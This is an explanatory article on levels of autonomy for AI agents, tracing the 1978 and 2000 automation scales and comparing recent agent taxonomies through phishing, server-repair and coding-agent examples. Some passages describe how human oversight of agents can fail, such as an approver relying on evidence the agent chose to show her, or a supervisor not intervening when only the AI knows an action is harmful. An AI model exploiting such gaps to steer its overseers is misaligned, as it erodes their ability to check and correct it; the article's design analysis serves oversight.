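# Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents: Assigning Decisions by Task, Risk and Urgency

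## What a level of autonomy is

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale of how much a machine may do without a person's involvement. The scale runs from the person doing all the work to the machine doing all of it without having to tell anyone. At the more usual levels in between, the machine suggests an action, acts once a person approves, or acts unless a person objects. Two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew up the best-known scale in 1978 while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles. Robot designers took it up, human-factors researchers applied it to aircraft cockpits, and since 2023 researchers and companies have rewritten it for AI agents.

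An AI agent is a software system that runs on one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment, such as fetching a web page, clicking a button, sending a message or running code. If a company connects an agent to its mail system, the agent can delete mail. Someone has to decide whether it may do so without asking or only after a person has reviewed the deletion. A level of autonomy is a concise way to record that decision.

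### Ability, access and permission

People often use "autonomous" to cover properties of an AI agent that vary separately, including its capability and its access to tools. Capability is what an agent is technically able to do, regardless of what it is permitted to do. Developers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A tool is software through which an agent acts on its environment, such as a web browser or a calculator program. An agent without a browser cannot shop online, however good its model is.

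*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. This adapts a definition common in robotics, the ability to run for a long time without a human operator, but treats autonomy as a design decision instead of an ability.

Two of their examples show that the properties can vary independently. An agent that scores well on benchmarks has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background of an application, doing calculations that nobody checks. They also describe an imaginary research assistant at a range of autonomy settings, with the same model, tools and user request throughout. At the low end, it offers search queries and summaries while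 the user plans the work. At the high end, it plans, gathers data, writes the code and delivers a finished report. The user has gone from operator to observer and can only read the logs or press an emergency off-switch.

Autonomy can be set separately from capability only up to a point. A developer can restrict a strong agent, but giving a weak agent more autonomy doesn't enable it to finish hard work alone, and it will just fail without supervision. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability can influence autonomy, and the weak agents they would let work alone are ones with simple, well-defined tasks.

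*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that "autonomy" has two everyday senses. One is self-sufficiency, or getting by without outside help, as when a Roomba vacuums a room unassisted. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. The Mars rover had little of this because NASA engineers controlled it tightly. Capability bears on self-sufficiency, while permission, which a designer grants when assigning a level, bears on self-directedness.

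A level of autonomy is a standard way of dividing decision rights between a person and a machine for one kind of decision. A decision right is permission to propose, choose, approve, veto or carry out a given kind of action. It is separate from access to a tool, so an agent may have the password to a mail system but be under standing orders to ask before deleting messages, or it may have its owner's permission to delete any message but an account that can only read them.

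### From undersea vehicles to a ten-point scale

The division goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory. A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance, in this case an underwater vehicle with sensors and manipulator arms for searching, recovering objects and handling equipment. Controlling one entirely by hand was tedious and error-prone, but nobody knew how to build a fully autonomous robot. As Johnson and colleagues recount, the report therefore proposed intermediate levels of automation, which would bring some of the benefits of autonomy. It also proposed supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them.

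Sheridan gave another reason in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. He and Verplank wanted to counter the common view at the time that a system was either automated or not. The main guide to dividing work between people and machines was still Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A designer who follows such a list assigns each function entirely to people or to machines, whereas the levels split a single decision between them.

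The original table ran to three pages. For each level, it listed the human's part and the computer's part in separate columns, with arrows between them. It described both parts using a few elements: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. According to its title, the table covered only "a single elemental decisive step".

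That restriction matters for AI agents because their jobs involve many decisions. An agent that cleans up after an email attack searches mailboxes, judges messages, deletes some of them and perhaps writes to the affected staff. Its owner may let it search without oversight but require it to ask before every deletion, so calling the whole system "a level 5 agent" is shorthand at best.

Most readers know the scale from the much shorter, ten-line version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), an article that also applied levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) reprints those ten lines with light rewording. The table below puts them in plain words and adds who holds which right.

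| Level | What the machine does | Who lists the options | Who chooses | Who acts | What the person hears from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Person | Person | Person | Nothing |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Machine | Person | Person | All the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Machine | Person | Person | A shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Machine | Person | Person | One suggestion |
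| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Machine | Machine proposes, person approves | Machine | The plan, before anything happens |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it in a limited time | Machine | Machine, subject to veto | Machine | The plan, with some time to stop it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Machine | Machine | Machine | A report after every action |
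| 8 | Acts, then reports only if the person asks | Machine | Machine | Machine | A report on request |
| 9 | Acts, then reports only if it decides to | Machine | Machine | Machine | Whatever the machine selects |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Machine | Machine | Machine | Nothing |

Different levels transfer different rights from the person to the machine. Up to level 4, only the person acts, but the machine gains influence over the options. It lists them at level 2, may leave some out at level 3, and suggests just one at level 4. At level 5 the machine carries out the action if the person consents. At level 6 it no longer needs consent, and at level 7 the person can no longer object beforehand. From level 7 to level 10 the machine chooses and acts in the same way, and the only change is that the person is told less.

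Sheridan's 1992 wording, which Inagaki (2003) reprints in *Adaptive Automation*, shows how the levels build on one another, because levels 2 to 9 form one long sentence. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives, narrows it to a few or suggests one, and then executes *that suggestion* on approval, after a time for veto, or automatically. Every level from 5 upward therefore keeps the single suggestion of level 4 and changes only how much control the person has over it.

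### One agent at six levels

Suppose a company has an agent that searches staff mailboxes for phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. At two in the morning, it finds the same suspect message in forty mailboxes. The security team could leave the message alone, put a warning on it, quarantine it or delete it.

At level 2 the agent lists those four responses, and the analyst on duty picks one and carries it out herself. At level 4 the agent recommends only deletion. The analyst still has to delete the message herself, and she can quarantine it or ignore the advice instead. The agent doesn't need the power to delete anything at either level.

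When two aircraft are about to collide, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system gives the pilots an instruction such as "climb, climb, climb", and they should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki still puts the system at level 4, because pilots may disregard the instruction when they are sure it is wrong. The system also has no mechanical means of moving the aircraft, so raising it to level 5 would require adding that ability as well as changing the rules.

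At level 5 the phishing agent has the deletion tool. It prepares the deletion, shows it to the analyst, and waits for her to click. This is an approval gate, a point where the agent must wait for a person's consent, so if she doesn't answer, nothing is deleted. She still makes the decision, but she clicks once instead of deleting forty messages herself. If she is asleep, the message stays in all forty mailboxes until she wakes, and people who get up earlier may open it.

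At level 6 the agent announces that it will delete the message in thirty minutes, and it does so unless the analyst stops it. Those thirty minutes are a veto window, a limited time in which a person can halt an action that otherwise goes ahead. Her screen might look almost the same as it did at level 5, with the same message, the same proposal and one button. But if she is asleep, her silence now counts as consent and the agent deletes the message.

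When nobody is watching, the approval gate leaves staff exposed for hours if the message is phishing, while under the veto window a genuine notice from the firm that runs the payroll gets deleted. Neither arrangement is safer in general, although level 5 is lower on the scale and sounds more cautious.

A veto is also useful only if the human has time to use it, and versions of the scale differ on how much time the human gets. In the 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues reproduce it, the computer at level 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the ten-line list, the human has only "a restricted time to veto". Thirty minutes is ample at noon but may be useless at night, when the human may be asleep, and a ten-second window makes level 6 almost the same as level 7. Johnson and colleagues also note that the 1978 set of elements doesn't include "stop", though level 6 depends on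 somebody being able to stop the machine.

Even specialists can confuse consent with veto. Hornbæk and colleagues discuss a system that takes control of an aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground if the pilot fails to act. They place it anywhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on how long it gives the pilot and what it tells him. Level 5 cannot be right, because at that level the machine may act only if the pilot approves, so it could not take over from a pilot who does nothing.

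At level 7 the phishing agent deletes the message at once and sends a report naming the forty mailboxes. The analyst can no longer prevent the deletion, so the report's value depends on reversibility, meaning how quickly, easily and completely someone can undo the action. She can restore the payroll notice in the morning if the mail system keeps deleted messages for a month, but if the agent purged every copy, she can only learn of the loss.

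At level 10 the agent deletes the message and reports nothing, so she may first hear of it from a colleague whose mail has gone missing. The agent can have the same model and the same access to the mail system at level 5 and level 10. Autonomy is a design decision in the sense that the agent's owner can raise it by changing only the rules on consent and reporting.

### What the scale leaves open

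The ten-level scale contains no advice on which arrangement the security team should adopt. Critics faulted it for this, and Sheridan replied in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that guidance for system design "was never intended in the original paper". Johnson and colleagues quote another remark, in which he expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published level descriptions.

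The scale orders the possible arrangements from less automation to more. A higher number doesn't mean that an arrangement is better or that a team should aim for it. To choose between an approval gate and a veto window for deletions, the team needs facts that the scale doesn't provide: how often the agent mistakes real mail for phishing, whether deleted messages can be recovered, how soon staff open what they receive, and whether anyone is awake to respond.

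## Four functions that can be automated separately

The ten levels describe who chooses and who acts. They don't cover the earlier steps, in which the phishing agent searches the mailboxes and judges a message suspect before proposing to delete it. In their 2000 article, Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. A designer can automate each function to a different level.

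The division comes from a simple model of how people handle information. A person senses something, perceives it and holds it in working memory, decides what to do, and responds. Each step corresponds to a function a machine can perform. Only decision selection uses the ten numbered levels. The other three functions range from low to high automation without fixed levels, so a system's profile is one number and three rough grades.

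### What each function covers

Information acquisition means sensing and recording data. A civil air traffic radar that sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern automates this function at a low level. A display that sorts aircraft by urgency, or highlights one with a problem, automates more of it. At a higher level still, the machine filters the data and shows the controller only the items it has selected. Filtering may remove raw data that sorting and highlighting leave on the screen, and Parasuraman and colleagues expected this difference to affect how well people perform.

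Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data. At a low level, a cockpit display extends the course of a nearby aircraft to show where it is heading. At higher levels, the machine combines several variables into one value or writes a summary to suit the user's situation. One display aid for converging runways saves controllers from having to imagine the approach path of one aircraft laid over that of another.

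Decision selection means choosing among options. Unlike analysis, it requires assumptions about how good or bad each outcome would be. "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" uses as its main example two systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground. It places the ground proximity warning system at level 4 because the system recommends a single manoeuvre, which the pilot can ignore. It places the automatic ground collision avoidance system, then only proposed for combat aircraft, at level 7 because that system takes control if the pilot doesn't.

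Action implementation means carrying out the choice. When it is automated, a machine replaces a person's hand or voice. A photocopier can leave sorting and stapling to the user or do both itself. An air traffic controller who decides to pass an aircraft to the next sector presses one key, and the computer does the rest of the transfer.

That handoff shows why choosing and acting need separate levels. The controller decides without a suggestion from the computer, but the computer does nearly all the work of carrying out the decision. The ten-level scale has no level for this, because on that scale the computer carries out only its own suggestions.

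### The design procedure

A designer who follows Parasuraman and colleagues first picks a function to automate and then a level for it. The next step is to ask what that level would do to the people who work with the system. These effects are the primary criteria, and there are four of them:

- Mental workload, which automation should reduce but can also increase. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its 2003 design standard, warns against automation that adds work during take-off and landing and removes it during cruise, when pilots already have little to do.
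- Situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing and what will happen next. People notice changes less readily when someone or something else makes them.
- Complacency. An operator who trusts a machine that is nearly always right may stop checking it and miss a rare failure.
- Skill degradation, because people who no longer do a task get worse at it.

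The designer then applies the secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Parasuraman's companion article, *Designing automation for human use* (published online in 2010), adds how easily the automation fits with other systems. If a level fails either set of criteria, the designer changes it and applies both sets again. The designer then repeats the process for the other functions.

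The 2000 article gives a hypothetical example in which tests show that people and machine together do better as decision automation rises from level 1 to level 4, but worse above level 6. The primary criteria then give a range of 4 to 6, which reliability and cost might narrow to level 5.

The procedure falls short of the "objective basis" for these choices promised in the abstract. It specifies what a designer should measure and in what order, but not how to weigh one criterion against another when, for example, level 6 reduces workload but makes operators complacent. The designer also needs performance data for several levels of the same system, and these rarely exist before someone has built it. The companion article lists combining the qualitative method with quantitative models as an important task for future research.

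### Upper bounds for air traffic control

Parasuraman and colleagues apply the procedure to future air traffic control. They accept high levels of automation for information acquisition and analysis if the system proves reliable. For decisions, they accept high levels only when the risk is low. Otherwise, the computer should go no further than level 4, where it suggests a preferred option and leaves the controller to carry it out. For example, if an aircraft has to climb through another's altitude in crowded airspace, the computer may advise on how to keep the two apart, but the controller decides.

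They also recommend that designers who automate risky decisions further anyway keep action implementation at a moderate level, so that a person still has to act before the choice takes effect. That last step gives the controller another chance to catch a mistake.

All of these levels are upper bounds. A high limit on information analysis allows a designer to automate it heavily but doesn't require it, and the human-performance tests may support a lower level. A paper hosted by STS Roundtable objects that the four stages still imply that full automation is the goal. The air traffic recommendations don't fit that reading well, since they limit the computer to level 4 for decisions where mistakes could kill people.

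People who run computer systems now ask for a similar profile. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) surveyed software developers, including 101 who work on infrastructure and operations. Of these, 40.6% wanted AI to help with the first phase of responding to a service failure by finding which services the fault affects, which recent changes may have caused it, and how it compares with past incidents. They did not want AI to change live systems without explicit oversight. These answers are preferences, though, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues would want evidence of how well people perform under this arrangement.

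### A server agent in four parts

*Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026), whose subtitle includes "No Human Required", describes an agent that goes well beyond what those respondents wanted. The agent manages Elasticsearch, a program for storing and searching large amounts of data across many servers. The table profiles its fourth version, with grades based on applying the 2000 model to the published description.

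| Function | What the agent does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Checks fixed rules every 30 seconds. Every five minutes, a language model investigates with tools of its choice, including on the underlying operating system | High |
| Information analysis | Runs six prediction models and keeps a lasting record of past incidents | High |
| Decision selection | The language model chooses the repair | Level 7 or above |
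| Action implementation | Carries out the repair through its tools | High |

An average run takes about 150 seconds and 30 tool calls, or one call every five seconds. Nobody could approve each call at that pace, but an engineer could approve the few that change something. That would lower decision selection to level 5 and leave the other three grades unchanged. An owner who graded the whole agent with a single number might not notice this option.

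A single number also does not show how the agent changed between versions. The third version had limited prediction and predefined repairs, and it could not inspect the operating system. Diagnosing a later 18-hour outage depended on finding old files from another database on the host machine's disk. The fourth version can inspect that disk, and it chooses repairs instead of following a fixed list. If neither version asks before acting, both get the same number for consent, although the fourth has much wider access and discretion.

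There is little evidence that it works. The published figures include 300 successful runs, which would take only 25 hours at one run every five minutes. They show that the loop runs, but not how often its repairs would be right over months of faults.

Other agents have a different profile. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audits 22 systems that use language models to run online services. One of them, RCAgent, works inside Alibaba's cloud business. It chooses which diagnostic tools to use and returns a likely cause, a proposed solution, the supporting evidence and the name of the team responsible, but it cannot change anything. Its level of automation is high for information acquisition, around 4 for decision selection and close to zero for action implementation.

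By comparison, a simple script that restarts a server whenever it stops responding acts without human approval, so it gets at least level 7 for its one decision. On a single scale, the script ranks above RCAgent, even though it investigates nothing, has only one possible response, and has far less influence over what engineers believe about an outage.

Zhao and colleagues separate the task a system performs from its authority, which they define by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. Of the 22 systems, 14 only give advice, six investigate on their own without changing anything, and two make changes on their own within limits that people set beforehand. None waits for a person to approve each change. Nissist, one of the two that make changes, carries out repairs that its software supports and passes the rest to the engineer on call. Its evaluation was a user study with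 20 engineers and five incidents.

Even this authority scale mixes functions. A system moves from adviser to investigator when it starts choosing its own queries, which increases the automation of information acquisition. It moves up again when it starts making changes, which increases the automation of decision selection and action implementation. Designers can separate these functions in the software. *AOI* (2026) describes an agent system with a read-only component for diagnosis and a separate repair component that must pass a gate before it can write anything.

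The levels in a profile can also change during operation. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed for this, and *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes network agents whose authority rises and falls automatically.

### When the agent chooses what to look at

Parasuraman and colleagues admitted that their four-stage model of human thought was "almost certainly a gross simplification". The stages overlap in practice, and people act in order to perceive. They defended the model as useful for design, where it only has to distinguish functions that an engineer can automate separately.

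Language-model agents weaken even that defence, because they repeat the stages many times in one job. Zhao and colleagues model each step as a choice made by a single policy, a rule that picks the next step from six inputs: the possible causes the agent is considering, everything it has observed so far, a map of which services depend on which, stored knowledge such as repair guides, the available tools and the agent's permissions.

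The same policy determines whether the agent next makes a query, runs a test, takes an action, asks a human for help or stops. It can select only actions that the agent may take without a new human decision. Queries are subject to permission and budget limits but don't require anyone's consent.

Information acquisition therefore involves decisions, and it can involve actions too. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) describes three ways an agent can improve its evidence before a choice: fetching what is missing, rearranging what it has, or probing a system to provoke a revealing response. For example, an agent managing servers might restart one machine to see whether an error disappears. The purpose is to acquire information, but the restart also implements an action that customers connected to the machine will notice. Zhao and colleagues handle this by sorting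 tools into read, test and write categories, with stricter controls on writing.

How freely an agent should search can be decided separately from whether it may make repairs. Zhao and colleagues cite comparisons from live services that attribute much of an agent's advantage to gathering better evidence rather than reasoning better about the same evidence. But more freedom isn't always an improvement. In a test with deliberately introduced faults, an agent called Flow-of-Action, which had to follow standard operating procedures as it searched, located the fault in 64.01% of cases, compared with 35.50% for an agent without that constraint.

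The choice of evidence also affects the person who approves the repair. Suppose the server agent makes 30 tool calls and then asks an engineer to approve a restart, with three log lines as justification. She can refuse, so the decision is at level 5. But she is relying on evidence the agent selected, and if a disk is failing and the agent never checked it, her screen will not show the problem.

In the terms of the 2000 model, the agent has filtered the information instead of highlighting it. Schrills and Franke (2026) argue in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* that how an AI system filters its input may shape its behaviour as much as the decision that follows. They offer their model as a conceptual framework that still needs testing. Parasuraman and colleagues had recognised part of the problem when they noted that people can become complacent about automated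 information as well as automated decisions.

Information can be filtered before it reaches an agent. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) describes incident agents that use a condensed history of past faults. A language model first reduces each resolved incident to a small graph of problems, actions and observations, and the agents follow the best-supported paths through it. This takes much less computation than processing the raw records, but any detail the model leaves out can't reach the agent or the engineer through the graph.

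Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models the supervisor's position mathematically. In the model, only the AI knows how good its proposed action is, and only the human knows what she values. Tong identifies a region of avoidable harm, in which the AI knows that the action is harmful and a shutdown would help, but the human doesn't step in because she trusts her prior expectation. Giving her a stop button doesn't remove this harm, because it comes from a lack of credible communication between them.

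The FAA standard contains a partial remedy that predates language models. It calls for a way to check the information an automated system used as input, so that users can tell bad data from a bad algorithm. If a system fails to predict a conflict between two aircraft, the fault may lie in the radar or in the calculation. For the server agent, this would mean letting the engineer open the full logs and the list of queries. That would help her check the three lines she received, but she would still have to investigate on her own to find what the agent never looked for.

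Recent work on AI often leaves out the functions where this problem arises. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) does assign separate levels to separate steps, and it criticises studies that automated the whole analysis and left users only to accept or reject a recommendation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the 2000 model but rates each agent's autonomy on the single five-level scale by Feng and colleagues.

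Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adapts the 2000 model to AI agents in computer security but keeps only two of its four functions, decision selection and action implementation, which he considers the ones that matter for security actions. The omission shows in his decision to allow full autonomy for removing duplicate alerts and ranking the rest, on the grounds that this doesn't change the protected systems. But the ranking determines which alerts an analyst reads first, and perhaps which she never reads. Ghanem does require audits of how the ranking drifts over time.

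## Taxonomies written for AI agents

Most schemes researchers have written for AI agents since 2023 give the whole agent a single rating on a scale of five or six levels. The schemes rate different things, so their numbers are not interchangeable. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts three of the best-known schemes by whether they rate the tasks an agent performs, its role towards the user, or the user's role towards it. A fourth scheme, from the oil company ExxonMobil, has two scales, one for an agent's capabilities and one for what it is permitted to do.

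### The user's role and the machine's role

The five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* take their names from what the user does:

- **L1, operator.** The user plans the job and calls on the agent for help. The agent may suggest an action unprompted, but it waits for approval before carrying it out. It avoids choices that depend on the user's preferences.
- **L2, collaborator.** Both plan and work, often in parallel. The user can edit the agent's plan and output and take over its work at any point, so the two need a shared view of progress and a way to hand control back and forth.
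- **L3, consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, and it asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to edit the output or take over.
- **L4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants to take a consequential action. The user can specify in advance which actions need approval.
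- **L5, observer.** The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles by itself. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The boundary between L3 and L4 is the hardest to see in practice. In the research-assistant example, an L3 agent may ask the user what the final report should be like. An L4 agent picks a casual, bulleted format and asks the user only to confirm it.

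Both L1 and L4 have approval gates, but the L1 gate covers everything the agent proposes, while the L4 gate covers only consequential actions. On the ten-point scale, an L4 agent is therefore at level 5 for consequential actions and at level 7 or above for the rest. The L4 gate depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues list that as an unsolved problem.

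Their "user" can also be another AI agent. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user. The specialist could be at L1, the least autonomous level, with no person directing any of its work, because a low level guarantees human involvement only if the user is human.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) name their levels after the AI's role instead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool for dull subtasks, such as a grammar checker. At level 2 it is a consultant that takes a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator, and at level 4 it is an expert that leads the interaction while the person gives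 guidance or does subtasks. Level 5 is the "agent", a fully autonomous AI, which the paper classed as "not yet unlocked".

The two schemes share several terms but apply them to opposite parties. In Morris and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is the AI, and the person who calls it in stays in charge. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is the user, and the agent runs the job and asks for advice. If a product is said to work "at the consultant level", a reader can't tell whether the user or the AI is leading.

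The schemes also order the roles differently. Consultant ranks below collaborator in the 2023 scheme, where the roles describe the AI, and above it in the 2025 scheme, where they describe the user, because an adviser has less influence than a partner. The word "agent" is also confusing, since Morris and colleagues reserve it for the top level, while most people now use it for systems far below that. Product names can mislead too, as Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator at L2, where the user is a collaborator rather than an operator.

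Morris and colleagues also pair each autonomy level with the capability that would make it workable. They grade performance as emerging (about equal to an unskilled person), competent (from the 50th percentile of skilled adults), expert (from the 90th), exceptional (from the 99th) or superhuman. They separately record whether a system is narrow or general. An AI consultant becomes likely with an expert narrow system or an emerging general one. The general system can have a lower grade because its abilities are uneven, so it may already be good at the particular task. A fully autonomous agent becomes likely only with exceptional or superhuman general AI.

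These pairings are predictions, and capability is meant to "unlock" a level without dictating it. A designer may choose a lower level, or no AI at all, for teaching, exams, enjoyment or safety. Feng and colleagues criticize earlier frameworks for suggesting that strong capabilities are useful only at the higher levels. That criticism isn't quite fair to this framework.

Capability does seem to have affected one example, though. Morris and colleagues illustrate level 4, where the AI leads the interaction, with scientific discovery, such as protein folding. But a program that predicts a protein's shape when a scientist asks for it doesn't lead the interaction. It is better than any person at its task, yet it would rank low on the ten-point scale because it hardly acts on its own.

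### Levels borrowed from cars

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel started from the six levels of driving automation published by SAE International, the engineering body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 the car has one automated function. At level 2 it combines several, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 it handles all the driving under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take control. At level 4 it needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites these levels as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

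Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn the driver into a "principal", the person or group that directs the agent:

- **A.0, none.** The agent acts only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1, restricted.** It does one automated task, and everything else happens under direct oversight.
- **A.2, partial.** It does a range of tasks, with the principal engaged and ready to take control.
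- **A.3, intermediate.** It does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- **A.4, high.** It does every task alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
- **A.5, full.** It does every task without oversight or control.

The largest change from the driving levels is at level 3. A level 3 car does all of the driving in suitable conditions but may need the driver to take over at short notice. An A.3 agent does most of the tasks but needs the principal to answer questions about the important decisions.

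"Most tasks" is also harder to apply to an office assistant than to a car. Driving is one job, and people broadly agree on what it includes. An agent that handles mail, writes code and books travel has no fixed list of tasks, so there is no obvious total to measure "most" against.

AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both have a published rating of A.3. AlphaGo was given this rating because it plays without oversight but needs people to start and end games and deal with technical problems, and Claude because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. Neither explanation mentions critical decisions that need a person's input, even though the definition of A.3 includes them.

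Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its surroundings. It combines the strength of the agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in, which can be simulated, mediated by people, or physical. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets E.3, the same as one with intermediate powers that acts through people. AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy grade, but AlphaGo gets E.1 for efficacy and Claude gets E.3.

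### Permission on one ladder, capability on another

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction, whereas Feng and colleagues define it as a design choice. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give each idea its own ladder. An agent's Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, is what ExxonMobil authorises it to do. Its Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 to C5, is what it is technically able to do. (The company's A3 has no connection with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3.)

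An agent's capability limits its permission level, so a C3 agent may go no higher than A3, but the company can choose a lower level. It has deployed a C4 system at A3 and a C3 system at A2. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

Each permission level has a short description of the person's role. At A1, "hands on", the person calls the agent for a single, limited task. At A2, "instructions on", the agent gives advice and people take all the actions. At A3, "eyes on", the agent carries out workflows under supervision. At A4, "mind on", people set the goals and limits beforehand and don't approve individual steps. At A5, "mind off", people set policies, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them.

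The table sets the four schemes side by side. Levels on the same row have the same number, not the same meaning.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user is | Morris and colleagues: the AI is | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the agent does alone | Zheng and colleagues: the agent may | Zheng and colleagues: the agent can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No such level | Absent | Nothing | No such level | No such level |
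| 1 | An operator | A tool | One task | Do a single task when called | Perceive, with simple reasoning |
| 2 | A collaborator | A consultant | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Advise only | Reason well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | A consultant | A collaborator | Most tasks, with input on critical decisions | Carry out supervised workflows | Plan, use tools and finish a set task |
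| 4 | An approver | An expert | All tasks in certain circumstances | Pursue set goals without approval of each step | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | An observer | An "agent" | All tasks | Decide and act within set policies | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation |

Two schemes can give the same level number opposite rules. Feng and colleagues require an L4 agent to get approval for consequential actions, while Zheng and colleagues allow an A4 agent to take them without approval, even when they are irreversible. A company that applied the wrong scheme to "level 4" in a supplier's document could remove an approval step the supplier relied on.

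The permission ladder has problems of its own. An A2 agent only advises, while an A1 agent carries out a task when someone calls it, so moving from A1 to A2 can reduce what the agent does. At A3, the agent may need approval to act, or it may act without approval if someone can reverse the action or limit the damage, so A3 spans levels 5 to 7 on the ten-point scale.

### One coding agent on all four scales

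Suppose a software company has an agent that fixes bugs. When a developer assigns it a bug report, it drafts a plan and takes her comments. It then edits the code, runs the tests and commits the result to a separate branch, a copy of the code that customers don't use. It can't merge the branch into the live product until she approves.

Feng and colleagues would put this agent at L3, because the developer's advice shapes a plan that the agent carries out. In June 2025 they gave GitHub's Copilot agent the same level and gave Devin, another coding agent, L4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 also fits, since the agent does most of the work but needs the developer to decide whether to merge.

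Zheng and colleagues put advanced coding agents at C4. They count a commit to a code repository as reversible, unlike a command to an industrial chemical process, so the agent's permission for the commit is A3.

This agent's place on Morris and colleagues' scale is less certain. They list programming with a code-generating model under level 2, and this agent also works only when someone calls on it. But it agrees on a plan with the developer, which is closer to level 3. Their 2023 example doesn't settle where to place an agent that edits, tests and commits code by itself.

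Nearly every rating is a 3, which makes the schemes look more alike than they are. The differences appear when the company changes its rules or its model. It might drop the plan review and merge approval, leaving the developer able only to read logs or shut the agent down. Or it might keep both rules and install a stronger model.

| Scheme | Rating now | After dropping both reviews | After installing a stronger model |
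|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L3 | L5 | L3 |
| Morris and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Unclear: a person still starts the work, but the AI leads it | Same level, though higher ones may become workable |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | Probably A.4 | Unclear: "can perform" might mean ability or permission |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 | A4 | A3 |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | C4 | C4, or C5 if it can also monitor and adapt a whole operation |

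Only Feng and colleagues' scale and the ExxonMobil permission ladder clearly set an agent's level by the rules it operates under, regardless of the model. A security team that wants to know whether a person will see a change before customers do should use one of these. A team deciding whether an agent is good enough for a harder job needs the capability ladder.

On the ten-point scale, merging is at level 5, and committing to the branch is at level 7 if the agent reports every commit. If the company raised only the level for merging, none of the four schemes would show that just one decision had changed.

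### What happened to the four functions

None of the four schemes sets separate levels for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Morris and colleagues cite the 1978 and 2000 work mainly to explain how their own approach differs. They call the earlier work "computer-centric" because it measures how much control a designer hands over to computers, and they prefer to describe styles of interaction. Feng and colleagues cite neither. Zheng and colleagues recommend Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report to organisations that want to refine the boundaries between levels.

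An example from Feng and colleagues shows the problem with leaving out the functions. Their L4 research agent asks the user for passwords at login screens but skips other articles it can't open. It later asks the user to approve the report's format, but doesn't consult them about the missing articles, which could change the report's conclusions. An L2 agent tells the user when an article is behind a paywall and lets them decide whether to skip it. Under the 2000 model, a designer could require the L4 agent to do the same without limiting its autonomy elsewhere.

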